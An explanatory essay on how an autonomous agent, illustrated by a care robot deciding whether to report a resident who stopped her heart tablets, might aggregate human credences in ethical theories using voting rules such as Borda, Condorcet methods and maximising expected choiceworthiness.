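# Voting over human credences in ethical theories to guide an autonomous agent

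## The decision, the credences and the vote

An autonomous agent, such as a robot or a software assistant, sometimes has to choose between actions on which ethical theories disagree. One proposal is to hold a vote among the theories. The designer gives the agent several theories, a weight for each drawn from people's moral views, and a rule that turns the weighted verdicts into one action. The idea comes from the philosophical study of moral uncertainty, which asks what people should do when they don't know which moral view is right, even if they know all the facts. Most of the mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

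Suppose a resident of a home for the elderly tells a care robot that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because they make her dizzy, and asks it to tell nobody. The robot can keep the confidence, report her to the nurse, or stay and press her to tell the nurse herself. Participants in the study *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) wanted a care robot to keep its conversations with residents confidential. But *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which deals with a service robot in a care home, lists everyone's safety as a requirement alongside privacy and autonomy, and in this case those requirements conflict.

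A designer could settle the matter in advance by programming the robot with one theory. A utilitarian robot, which aims at the most well-being for everyone affected, would probably report her. A robot that follows a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, might treat the confidence as binding. A single theory is easier to program and check than several, but it is hard to choose one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that neither philosophers nor society at large agree on which theory is correct, and that attempts to merge the theories into one are also controversial. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) add in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that a society with diverse moral views may not endorse an agent that follows only one of them.

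Another argument applies even to a designer who answers to nobody else. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, imagines a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's. The whole vial would cure either the human or both chimpanzees. Splitting it would leave the human at 99% health and bring each chimpanzee to 50%. Splitting is not the best option on either moral view, but it is very nearly the best on both, and each alternative risks a serious wrong. An agent that follows one theory would never split the drug, because it always chooses the option that theory ranks first.

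### The formal setup

An *option* is anything the agent could choose. The options are mutually exclusive and together cover every choice available to the agent. An *ethical theory* is a function that ranks or scores the options. An option's score is its *choiceworthiness*, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The book also allows theories that are only partial views, such as a view on whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A theory's *credence* is the weight given to it.

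In the notation of Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, A is the set of options and T the set of theories. Each theory t assigns a real number t(a) to every option a. A credence function c gives each theory a weight c(t) between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1:

Σ c(t) = 1, summing over all t in T.

The agent keeps the same pair (T, c) from one decision to the next, while the options change. A *voting rule* takes the theories' rankings or scores of the options, along with the credence in each theory, and returns a choice.

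How much the numbers t(a) mean depends on the theory. An *ordinal* theory only ranks the options, so any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal: murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. A *cardinal* theory also gives the relative size of the gaps. Utilitarianism can do so through its treatment of risk. If saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two, the step from none saved to one is as large as the step from one to two. The unit and the zero point are still arbitrary. Scores of 0, 9 and 10 represent the same cardinal theory as 0, 90 and 100, which makes it hard to compare one theory's scores with another's.

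Here is the care robot's decision under three ethical theories, with invented credences. Under the third, an ethics of care, the choice depends on what would sustain the relationship between the people involved.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.45 | report, press her, keep silent |
| Deontology | 0.35 | keep silent, press her, report |
| Ethics of care | 0.20 | press her, report, keep silent |

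The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, follows the theory with the highest credence, so the robot reports. Comparing the options two at a time gives a different answer. Theories with a combined credence of 0.55 rank pressing her above reporting, and theories with a combined credence of 0.65 rank pressing her above silence. Pressing her is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in credence-weighted pairwise votes.

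### Two meanings of credence

The 0.45 in the table could mean that one person thinks utilitarianism is 45% likely to be right, which is how MacAskill and colleagues use the word "credence". It could also mean that 45% of a population endorses utilitarianism. Szabo and Modgil mostly mean this, and mention the other reading in a footnote. Other papers mix the two meanings. Ecoffet and Lehman define credence as the degree of belief of the agent or its designer, suggest a survey of stakeholders as one way to set it, and later treat it as the fraction of an imagined electorate. Szabo and colleagues describe it as confidence, then formally define it as the extent to which a society advocates the theory.

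The formulas work whether the numbers in the table represent each resident's credences or the share of residents convinced of each theory, but the situations differ. If every resident has these credences, each is unsure and has their own reason to want the robot to hedge. If instead 45% are convinced utilitarians, 35% are convinced deontologists and the rest are convinced of the ethics of care, nobody is unsure, and a compromise is a way of sharing power among people who think one another mistaken. A good argument ought to change a resident's confidence in a theory, whereas population shares can change just because new residents move in.

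A weight that measures support for a theory can track whether the theory is true, but 90% support does not by itself make it 90% likely to be true. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point to a literature on voting to settle questions of fact, which suggests that input from a broader group gives more accurate answers. The classic result in that field, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that voters' errors are independent. In ethics, there is no agreed list of answers against which to test the first assumption, and people who grew up in one culture plausibly share many of their errors.

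A theory can also have strong support but be hard to apply reliably in the case at hand. Szabo and Modgil describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room holds an unconscious patient and the other holds a stock of scarce insulin. Credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast of how long the blockade will last, and the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to make a good one. Credences based on people's answers to a general question about ethics don't account for that limitation. Szabo and Modgil therefore give the utilitarian evaluation a reliability of 0.1, multiply the credence by it, and rescale so the weights sum to 1. For the insulin room, utilitarianism drops from 0.6 to about 0.13 and deontology rises from 0.4 to about 0.87.

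None of this rules out the population reading. A care home may have good reasons to let its robot reflect the residents' views without assuming that those views are correct. But the case for the robot is then that it treats the residents fairly, not that it probably does the right thing.

### From questions to action

The whole procedure has six steps.

1. *Question people.* The designer asks residents, relatives and nurses how plausible they find each theory, or gives them made-up dilemmas to judge.
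2. *Infer credences.* The designer turns each person's answers into weights. Someone who sides with deontology in seven out of ten dilemmas might get a weight of 0.7 for it. This is a crude estimate, since people can choose the deontologist's action for other reasons.
3. *Pool.* Some method, such as averaging, combines everyone's weights into a single credence function c.
4. *Evaluate.* Faced with an actual case, the robot lists its options and computes each theory's ranking or scores.
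5. *Vote.* The voting rule combines these evaluations, weighted by c.
6. *Act.* The robot carries out the winning option.

The first three steps can take place long before the robot meets the resident with the heart tablets, and the last three recur at every decision. The method combines views twice, over people in step 3 and over theories in step 5. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish the two in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* and argue that the first cannot replace the second. Collecting people's views doesn't avoid moral philosophy, because somebody still has to make the moral decisions about who gets a say, how to measure their judgments and which procedure combines them.

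A designer could also leave the theories out and let people vote on the actions themselves. People can't be convened for every decision, so a model fitted to each person's past choices could vote in their place. Szabo and Modgil start from a similar pipeline, which they credit to Noothigattu and colleagues. It elicits people's judgments in simulated dilemmas, infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) for each person, and combines these into one for the agent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a related but cruder method that trains chatbots on people's choices between outputs. Conitzer and colleagues note that when people disagree, this training already combines their preferences, but in an opaque way.

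If people vote on actions, nobody has to draw up a list of ethical theories, and a person whose outlook fits none of the theories still counts in full. But a vote on an action mixes values with beliefs about the facts. A resident who wrongly thinks the tablets are useless will vote for silence even if she cares only about health. If people instead give their credences in theories, they supply only the values and the robot supplies the medical facts, which is an improvement if the robot has the facts right.

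A vote on actions can also ignore residents' uncertainty. Suppose all hundred residents hold the credences in the table, and each votes for the action favoured by the theory they find most plausible. Reporting wins by 100 votes to 0, but pressing her wins if the same credences are used in a pairwise vote among the theories. If instead each resident is certain of one theory, in proportions that match those credences, and submits that theory's full ranking, the two procedures are identical under any given voting rule. The choice between them therefore matters most when individual residents are unsure which theory is right.

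### Arrow's theorem when the voters are theories

Whichever way the credences arise, the designer still needs a voting rule, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 limits what any such rule can do. Ecoffet and Lehman restate his conditions with theories in the place of voters:

- *Non-dictatorship:* the outcome does not simply follow one predetermined theory.
- *Pareto:* if every theory ranks one option above another, the rule does not choose the second.
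- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* adding an option that the rule does not choose makes no difference to which of the others it chooses.

With three or more options, no deterministic rule that must handle any rankings the theories produce can meet all three conditions. Any such rule that satisfies Pareto and independence is a dictatorship.

Arrow's theorem applies to ethical theories as well as to people. It concerns functions that take in a list of rankings and give back a collective ranking or choice, and a set of ordinal theories supplies such a list. The theorem still applies when the theories have unequal weights, because Arrow never required that voters count equally, and a credence-weighted rule is still a function of the rankings once the credences are fixed. The theorem does allow rules like My Favourite Theory, which satisfies Pareto and independence by copying one theory's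 ranking and so makes that theory a dictator in Arrow's sense.

The agent can avoid the theorem's result by adding up credence-weighted scores, as the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness does, but this requires the theories to give scores on a common scale, and comparisons between theories are hard to make. The theorem as stated here also doesn't cover rules that use chance, such as some versions of a moral parliament in which delegates represent the theories, but these rules have difficulties of their own.

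Otherwise one of the conditions must be given up. Pareto looks the safest, though it rests on the setup's assumption that each theory has the same weight for every option. Szabo and Modgil drop that assumption, for the reason the firefighting robot illustrates, and Pareto can then fail. In their example, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the left. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted sums are 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot chooses the right room. They relate this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are merged, and they blame methods of combining that ignore context. One could equally conclude that weights should not vary by option, since the two sums in effect come from different electorates.

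The condition usually given up is independence, which requires that the choice stay the same when an option that was not chosen is removed. A case from MacAskill shows why this is hard to satisfy. A manager must hire one of three candidates, with 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Any rule that follows the larger credence when only two candidates remain therefore violates independence, whichever candidate it picks from the three. If it picks C, B wins once A withdraws. If it picks A, C wins once B withdraws, and if it picks B, A wins once C withdraws.

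MacAskill thinks this dependence on the available options is less damaging for theories than for electorates. In an election it gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, but theories are not agents and cannot do this (although the people who report the credences can misreport them). He adds that some ordinary moral views also depend on the available options. Someone might think we should mend a large number of broken arms rather than cure one person of AIDS or relieve a vast number of headaches, but that we should relieve the headaches instead of mending the arms if curing the AIDS patient is not an option.

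Giving up independence leaves many voting rules, which can each choose a different option. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options: four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda rule, which gives an option a point for each option ranked below it, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, elects B. If five theories ranked the care robot's options in these ways, with credences in the same proportions, the robot's action would depend on which of the three rules its designer had chosen.

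## Choosing a voting rule when theories only rank the options

When theories only rank the options, the agent can't add up scores, but it can add up its credence in the theories that rank an option first, or in those that rank one option above another. Some theories don't provide a full ranking. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, suggests that a theory need only sort options into permissible and impermissible. An extreme libertarian view, for example, might consist of absolute prohibitions and treat everything else as equally acceptable.

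The care robot's choice shows how the rules differ. This time the credences are slightly different, and the ethics of care ranks silence above reporting.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | report, press her, keep silent |
| Deontology | 0.35 | keep silent, press her, report |
| Ethics of care | 0.25 | press her, keep silent, report |

### Five procedures

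*My Favourite Theory* still follows utilitarianism, which has the most credence, so the robot reports. Gustafsson (2022) remarks in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people handle moral uncertainty this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly.

*My Favourite Option* picks the option most likely to be right. For each option, the robot adds up the credences of the theories that put it first. Reporting gets 0.40, silence 0.35 and pressing her 0.25, so the robot again reports. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory can disagree when several theories put the same option first. Suppose deontology only forbids reporting and ranks the other two options equally. Theories with a combined credence of 0.60 then put pressing her first, so My Favourite Option chooses it, while My Favourite Theory still chooses reporting.

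A *runoff* first eliminates pressing her, the option with the least first-place credence. The ethics of care ranks silence second, so its 0.25 credence moves to silence. Silence now has 0.60 against 0.40 for reporting, so the robot keeps silent.

*Condorcet methods* compare the options in pairs. Pressing her beats reporting by 0.60 to 0.40 and silence by 0.65 to 0.35, so it is the Condorcet winner. Every Condorcet method chooses the option that beats all the others when there is one, but the methods differ when the majorities form a cycle. A simple one, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose largest defeat is smallest. The manager with three job candidates faced such a cycle, and this method picks C, whose only loss is the narrowest of the three.

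The *Borda rule* gives an option one point for each option below it in a theory's ranking and weights the points by credence:

- Report: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- Press her: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25
- Keep silent: 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95

The robot presses her. MacAskill and colleagues score each option slightly differently, by the number of options below it minus the number above it. This gives the same winner when there are no ties, and it stops a theory from gaining or losing influence just because it ranks some options equal.

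### MacAskill's case for Borda

MacAskill argued for the Borda rule in a 2016 article, which supplies most of a chapter in his later book with colleagues. His argument against the two favourite rules uses the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd outside wants a conviction, and if she acquits, it will riot and several people will die. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a utilitarian view, which ranks the options from best to worst as convict, retrial, acquit. She has 34% in a common-sense view (retrial, acquit, convict) and 31% in a deontological view (acquit, retrial, convict).

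Under both favourite rules, Julia should convict an innocent man because conviction leads by one percentage point. But views with 65% of her credence rank conviction last, and she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. The favourite rules can't take this into account because they ignore everything below first place. Borda gives the retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

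My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill imagines someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but doesn't know how much more. They spread their credence over many versions of prioritarianism, giving each less than they give utilitarianism. If every version recommends one action and utilitarianism recommends another, My Favourite Theory follows utilitarianism, which the person thinks is almost certainly false.

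Gustafsson, who defended the rule in an earlier paper with Torpman, replies that if the versions belong together, there must be a principled way of grouping them, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If they don't, he argues, the objection relies on adding up the credence behind an action, as My Favourite Option does, and that can lead to cyclic choices. This is a fair challenge, but the grouping Gustafsson suggests doesn't help the person in the example. It treats two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ, so the versions of prioritarianism could still count separately.

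Runoffs fail for a different reason: extra support can make an option lose. Suppose the robot has these credences:

- 0.37 in a theory that ranks the options report, press her, keep silent
- 0.33 in one that ranks them press her, keep silent, report
- 0.30 in one that ranks them keep silent, report, press her

The runoff eliminates silence first and passes its credence to reporting, which wins by 0.67 to 0.33. If 0.05 of credence moves from the theory that ranks reporting last to the theory that ranks it first, the credences become 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30. The runoff then eliminates pressing her first and passes its credence to silence, which beats reporting by 0.58 to 0.42. MacAskill and colleagues reject runoffs because an option can lose when the theory that ranks it first gains credence.

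Condorcet methods are harder to dismiss, since they choose the retrial in Julia's case and voting theorists regard them highly. The objection is that they can violate a condition MacAskill and colleagues call Updating Consistency, which says that raising the credence in a theory, and lowering the others in proportion, should not make the result worse according to that theory. This matters because an agent's credences should shift as it meets new arguments. In their counterexample, a military commander, Jane, must get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb a munitions factory, go as planned with moderate arms, or arm her soldiers heavily, which would kill all the enemy troops. She then hears new arguments that raise her credence in the strictest view on the list from 1/16 to 5/20.

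| View | Before | After | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, as planned, heavy arms |
| Partial to her own side | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, as planned |
| Mildly non-consequentialist | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, as planned, factory |
| Moderately non-consequentialist | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, as planned, heavy arms, hospital |
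| Strictly non-consequentialist | 1/16 | 5/20 | as planned, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

Before Jane becomes more confident in the strict view, the Simpson–Kramer method picks heavy arms, whose worst defeat is by 4/16. Afterwards it picks bombing the factory, whose worst defeat is by 2/20, while heavy arms now loses one comparison by 8/20. The strict view ranks heavy arms above bombing the factory, so Jane's increased confidence in that view led to an action it ranks lower. Borda instead switches from the hospital, which the strict view ranks last, to heavy arms, which it ranks second.

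More refined Condorcet methods make the same switch in this case. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method violates the equivalent condition for elections in some cases. Among commonly discussed voting systems, only scoring rules satisfy the condition. A scoring rule gives each option points for its position in each ranking and picks the option with the highest total.

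My Favourite Option is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for any other, so MacAskill needs two further conditions to reach Borda. One is that each place must earn more points than the place below it. The other, Cancellation, requires all the options to tie whenever, for every pair, the credence in theories that prefer one option equals the credence in theories that prefer the other. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies the election version of Cancellation.

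Cancellation is open to doubt. Suppose the robot has 0.5 credence in a theory that ranks reporting first, pressing her second and keeping silent last, and 0.5 in one that reverses this order. Borda gives every option one point, so they tie. Someone might reasonably prefer pressing her, because it is second-best on both theories and so avoids any chance of the worst. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is a form of risk aversion. They favour risk neutrality by default when theories give scores, and they see no reason to be more cautious when theories only give rankings.

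### Whether the points are hidden scores

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, objects that this approach doesn't take ordinal theories seriously. The Borda rule treats every step in a ranking as equal in size. Tarsney argues that this is arbitrary unless hidden cardinal values lie behind the rankings, and an ordinal theory has no such values.

The spacing between ranks can change what the care robot does. If first place earns 1 point, last place 0 and second place s, where s is between 0 and 1, the totals are 0.40 for reporting, 0.25 + 0.75s for pressing her and 0.35 + 0.25s for silence. Pressing her wins if s is above 0.2, as it is under Borda, which spaces the ranks equally and so sets s at 0.5. Reporting wins if s is below 0.2. If second place is nearly as bad as last place on all three theories, there is little reason to choose a compromise that comes second on two of them.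 The theories only rank the options, so they can't settle whether second place is that bad.

MacAskill and colleagues treat Borda points as part of a procedure for reaching a decision, not as a measure of how choiceworthy an option is according to an ordinal theory. Young's theorem supports their position because its conditions don't involve distances between options. But their defence of Cancellation relies on risk neutrality, under which an equal chance of the best and worst outcomes is worth the average of the two. A ranking has no average until someone decides how far apart its places are, so it is unclear what it would mean to be risk-neutral between first place and last.

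Someone persuaded by Tarsney's objection would give up Cancellation, and perhaps scoring rules altogether. A defender of Borda has to accept equal spacing between ranks as a convention, justified by the lack of any reason to make one gap larger than another.

### How to count the options

Another objection to Borda is that its result depends on how finely the options are divided. Suppose the robot can only report or press her, with 0.6 credence in a theory that favours reporting and 0.4 in one that favours pressing her. Reporting wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now the designer notices that the robot could also press her in a slightly ruder tone, which both theories rank just below pressing her politely.

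| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.6 | report, press politely, press rudely |
| Second theory | 0.4 | press politely, press rudely, report |

Reporting now gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. Pressing her politely gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 and wins. Both theories rank the rude version below the polite one, so the robot will never choose it, but adding it to the list changes what the robot does.

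Borda's violation of independence was easier to excuse in the manager's case, where each candidate was the best choice on some theory, than it is here, where every theory agrees that the extra option is worse than one already on the list. This weakness is well known in social choice theory, and Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, considers Borda's sensitivity to inferior options and to minor variants, or "clones", a severe problem. It is a practical problem for a robot, because software that generates possible actions may well produce dozens of near-duplicates of one action and only one version of another.

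MacAskill replies by using a *measure*, which assigns every option a share of the space of possibilities, with the shares adding up to 1. Under each theory, an option's Borda score is then the total share of the options ranked below it minus the total share of those ranked above it. If an option is split into two versions, they divide its share between them.

MacAskill and colleagues test this on a case with a runaway train. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead of five, or push a large man in front of it. Given her credences, she flicks the switch under ordinary Borda. But if she can flick it either left or right, counted as two equally good options, she does nothing under the same rule. If each of the three original options gets a share of 1/3, and the two flicks divide theirs into 1/6 each, the scores are the same as before the split, so she still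 flicks the switch.

The measure works here because the two flicks are tied on every theory. It works less well for the rude robot. If reporting gets a share of 1/2 and the polite and rude versions get 1/4 each, reporting scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Pressing her politely scores 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.5) + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15 and still wins. Reporting wins again only if the rude version's share is below 0.2. A designer could assign it a share that small, but needs a reason other than getting the expected answer.

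Gustafsson asks where the shares come from. In a related paper, MacAskill and two co-authors suggest using the agent's "fundamental prior", roughly the probability it would give each option before it had any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on probabilities the agent held in the past, and he agrees with the economist Marcus Pivato that the measure is an ad hoc addition. He also points out that gaining a duplicate option is different from splitting one option into two. If the duplicate is a new option with its own share, the measure doesn't cancel its effect. Gustafsson makes this point about variance voting, which rescales theories' scores before adding them, but it applies equally to Borda.

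Tarsney objects that there may be no natural way to define the measure without letting irrelevant facts about the situation affect the decision. If a designer sets each option's share by the range of physical movements that count as that option, the robot could treat the same resident differently in two buildings just because one has many routes to the nurse's office and the other has only one.

The agent could also score each option against every conceivable option instead of just those available. Adding or removing an available option would then not change the scores. But the agent would need to know how its options rank among everything anyone could ever do, which MacAskill and colleagues think is very difficult or impossible. They prefer to compare only the available options, though they say they are not confident about it.

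### The uncovered set

Tarsney's alternative is a Condorcet method named after the political scientist Richard McKelvey. One option *covers* another if it meets three conditions:

1. It beats the other option in a pairwise vote.
2. It beats every option that the other one beats.
3. Every option that beats it also beats the other one.

The *uncovered set* contains all the options that no other option covers, and the agent may choose any of them.

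A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so in the robot's original three-way choice the uncovered set contains only pressing her. When the designer adds the rude version to the two-way choice, reporting still beats both ways of pressing her by 0.6 to 0.4, so it covers both and remains the only permitted option. The rule assigns no points, so nobody has to decide how far apart the places in a ranking are or find a measure to deal with the rude version.

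Tarsney claims that this rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection about changes of credence, and Jane's case supports this. Before she hears the new arguments, bombing the factory covers going as planned, and she may choose the hospital, the factory or heavy arms. Afterwards, bombing the hospital covers bombing the factory, and she may choose the hospital, heavy arms or going as planned. The list has gained going as planned, the strict view's favourite option, and lost bombing the factory, its second-worst, so it has improved by that view's ranking. The rule still can't avoid the objection entirely, because Moulin's theorem applies to Condorcet methods in general.

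The rule's main drawback is that it often permits several options. In the manager's case, every candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, and none covers another, so the manager may hire any of them. MacAskill thinks C is obviously the right choice, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and C comes first in the one with the most credence. Bombing a hospital is among Jane's permitted options both before and after she changes her mind. A robot that has to pick one option would need a further rule for choosing among the permitted ones, and that rule would have to avoid the faults that led Tarsney to reject Borda.

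MacAskill gives up the principle that an option should win if it beats every other in pairwise votes, and he accepts that the result depends partly on which options are listed. Tarsney accepts that his approach won't give a definite answer in every case and doesn't guarantee Updating Consistency.

### When every theory rates the plan worse

The objections so far concern single decisions. Gustafsson argues that over a series of decisions, these rules can lead an agent to follow a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory it takes seriously.

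His basic case starts with credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. The agent knows that it is about to hear a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them, say to 0.6, but it doesn't know which. After hearing the argument it faces a choice between a compromise and a one-sided option:

| News favours | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | One-sided | 5 | 1 |
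| Theory 1 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | One-sided | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If the news favours theory 1, the agent has 0.6 credence in a theory that ranks the one-sided option first and 0.4 in a theory that ranks it last. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and Borda all choose the one-sided option. They do the same if the news favours theory 2.

Before the news arrives, the agent can calculate the expected value of always choosing the one-sided option. The chance that theory 1 is true and the news favours it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that theory 1 is true gives a 0.6 chance that the news favours theory 1 if it is true. The plan's expected value on theory 1 is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the compromise has a value of 4. The figures for theory 2 are the same. Whichever theory is true, the agent should expect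 to do worse by following its voting rule. The same happens whenever the news shifts its credence by less than 0.25.

In the first version, the available options depend on which theory the news supports, which might seem contrived. In Gustafsson's second version, the news arrives first and a separate random event then determines the choice the agent faces. With the same shift to 0.6, following any of these rules has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while always compromising has a value of 6.

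Each calculation assumes that one theory is true and uses only that theory's values, so none of them compares units across theories. The argument also applies to rules that Gustafsson doesn't name. When two theories disagree about two options and share no common scale, an agent can only go by which theory has more credence. A runoff, a Condorcet method and the uncovered set all pick that theory's favourite too.

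However, Gustafsson's argument needs theories that give scores as well as rankings. If theory 1 only ranks the one-sided option first, the compromise second and the other one-sided option last, it doesn't determine whether a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the last is better or worse than the compromise for certain. Someone could therefore keep Borda for purely ordinal theories and accept the argument against it for theories that give scores. MacAskill would lose little, since he already rejects Borda for the latter. But variance voting, his preferred rule when scores can't be compared across theories, fails in the same way.

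A defender of the voting rules could also have the agent choose a plan at the start and stick to it. The credences are equal then, and Borda applied to whole plans selects the compromise. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to ignore moral evidence that arrives later, and that its choice would depend on options it can no longer reach. He also sees no reason why one moment should have authority over all later ones. A designer could easily program a robot to follow a fixed plan, but that wouldn't explain why the plan is still the right one after the robot has learned something.

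Gustafsson would give up the ban on comparing theories. The agent could then fix an exchange rate between the two theories' units and maximise expected value. At a rate of one to one, it chooses the compromise both times. If one unit on theory 1 counts for ten on theory 2, it takes the one-sided option when the news favours theory 1 and the compromise otherwise. This plan has an expected value of 4.6 on theory 1 and 2.8 on theory 2. Compared with always compromising, it is better on theory 1 and worse on theory 2.

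If the agent keeps to one exchange rate, whatever it is, it won't choose a plan that every theory rates worse. Gustafsson says he knows of no principled way to pick the rate, but thinks maximising expected value may still be the best approach. The only alternative he mentions is that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory, but he notes that this doesn't tell an uncertain agent which theory to believe.

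## Choosing a voting rule when theories score the options

When theories give scores as well as rankings, the agent can use the extra information. The most direct way is to multiply each theory's score for an option by the credence in the theory and add up the results:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a), summing over all t in T.

This sum is the option's *expected choiceworthiness*, and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means picking the option with the highest sum. Here is the care robot's choice again, with the credences and rankings from the last example and some invented scores.

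| Theory | Credence | Report | Press her | Keep silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Ethics of care | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Reporting gets 0.40 × 10 = 4.0, and silence gets 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.75. Pressing her gets the highest score, 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.8, so the robot presses her.

### Moral risk and factual risk

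The main reason to use scores is that theories can disagree about how much a decision matters. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 49% credence that it is much worse. This person could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. Refusing is slightly wrong on the first view, while doing the harm is gravely wrong on the second. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both recommend the harm because of a two-point difference in credence, which looks reckless.

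MEC treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, where the standard approach is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. MacAskill and colleagues argue that both kinds of uncertainty call for this approach. It can apply to moral theories even though each is either necessarily true or necessarily false, because the same is true of mathematical claims. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

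MacAskill and colleagues also argue that the same rule should cover factual and moral uncertainty because people can't always tell which kind they have. Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She may be unsure what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or unsure which traits make something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it could make sense for her to spend a lot of money finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and colleagues don't insist on risk neutrality, and they would accept caution about moral gambles if the same caution turns out to be right for factual ones.

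These arguments assume that credence means confidence. If the robot's credences are instead the shares of a population that hold each theory, a convinced deontologist isn't gambling on utilitarianism, so the comparison with a bet doesn't apply. The formula can still be used, and Szabo and colleagues note that social choice theorists know it as weighted utilitarianism. But the argument for it is then that fairness requires giving more influence over a decision to people whose moral views attach more importance to it.

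### Why the units matter

MEC only works if a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another, but a cardinal theory's unit is arbitrary. Any of the three options in the table above can win, depending on the units. If the designer multiplies deontology's scores by ten, silence wins with 36.25 against 26.7 for pressing her. If the designer multiplies utilitarianism's scores by ten instead, reporting wins with 40 against 36.6.

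A designer who takes something two theories agree on as their common unit can get different exchange rates from different cases. MacAskill and colleagues test this approach on utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the designer could use saving one life as the unit. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each, and the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total years to give extra weight to those who have had less. If both have lived 16 years, saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both have lived 64 years, the utilitarian value is still 9 but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian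 ones.

Even an exchange rate that seems natural can have absurd results. In an example MacAskill and colleagues quote, the philosopher Brian Hedden compares the view that total happiness matters with the view that average happiness matters, and treats one unit of total happiness as equal to one unit of average happiness. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. MEC recommends the policy unless credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

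Because each theory's unit is arbitrary, some philosophers conclude that comparisons between theories are meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this conclusion is too strong, because some comparisons are obvious. For example, one version of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another also counts animals. They agree about humans, so a human life should be worth the same on both.

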